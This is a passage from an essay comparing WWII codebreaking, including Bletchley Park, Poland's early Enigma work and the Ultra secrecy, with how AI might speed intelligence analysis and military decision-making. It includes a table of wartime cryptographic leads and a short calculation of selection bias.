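| Ships and aircraft at Malta | Better designs and plans | Building them, moving them and training crews |

The savings in the first three rows could be very large. With enough machines to do the clerical work, the four codebreakers would not have had to write to Churchill. An AI system could also have reread all the old decrypts whenever a new fact changed their meaning, which no team of indexers could do.

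Danzig gave ChinaTalk some evidence about analysts in July 2025. He had spent six months on a paper about AI and cybersecurity when a colleague sent him a paper on a related subject that an AI system had written in what he estimated was six minutes. He thought it missed the central point but was "in the ballpark", and that his own was better, but not far better. This is one person's impression of a much older system, so it probably understates what AI can do now, but an intelligence report that misses the central point can be worse than no report.

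Suppose a new source takes ten months to affect the fighting: four to recruit and train staff, three to collect enough messages to understand the enemy, and three to persuade commanders. If AI eliminated the need to recruit and train staff, the delay would fall to six months, but those six are harder to remove. A commander can learn to trust a source quickly if it is right about something he can check, as the US Ninth Army did after counting its prisoners at Brest. But before the Ardennes offensive, the senior headquarters already had good evidence of an attack, but also a theory that explained it away. Faster translation would not have helped, although an AI analyst that kept raising the possibility of an attack might have.

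A government could go further and let AI make the decisions, so that no commander had to be persuaded, but it would then have to trust the AI with far more than writing reports.

### Poland and the successes people remember

Bletchley Park is famous because it succeeded, so it is a misleading guide to how often a technical lead brings military success. Poland read German military Enigma messages years before anyone else, but Germany and the Soviet Union still conquered the country in about five weeks in 1939.

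Poland is an imperfect test, because German cipher changes had shut its codebreakers out of most of the traffic by the end of 1938. But reading every message would hardly have made up for Germany's greater strength. Poland therefore got little from its early lead, while Britain, which had the resources for the complementary investment, got a great deal.

Other leads from the same war had mixed results:

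| Lead | Military effect | What happened to that side |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France read German keys in the spring of 1940 | Almost none in Norway or France | France fell and Britain fought on |
| Britain reads naval Enigma from June 1941 | Perhaps a million tons of shipping saved that year | It won in the Atlantic |
| Germany reads American reports from Cairo in 1942 | Helped Rommel against the British | It lost in Africa |
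| Germany reads the Allied convoy cipher in 1942–43 | Perhaps 60 to 100 more ships sunk on the main routes | It lost in the Atlantic |

Selective memory could make quick success from a technical lead seem much more common than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 technical leads in war bring quick success, and people remember 18 of those but only 8 of the other 80. Quick successes would then make up 69% of remembered cases but only 20% of all cases.

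Secrecy may have the opposite effect. Britain hid Ultra for almost thirty years after the war, and governments may still be hiding other successes.
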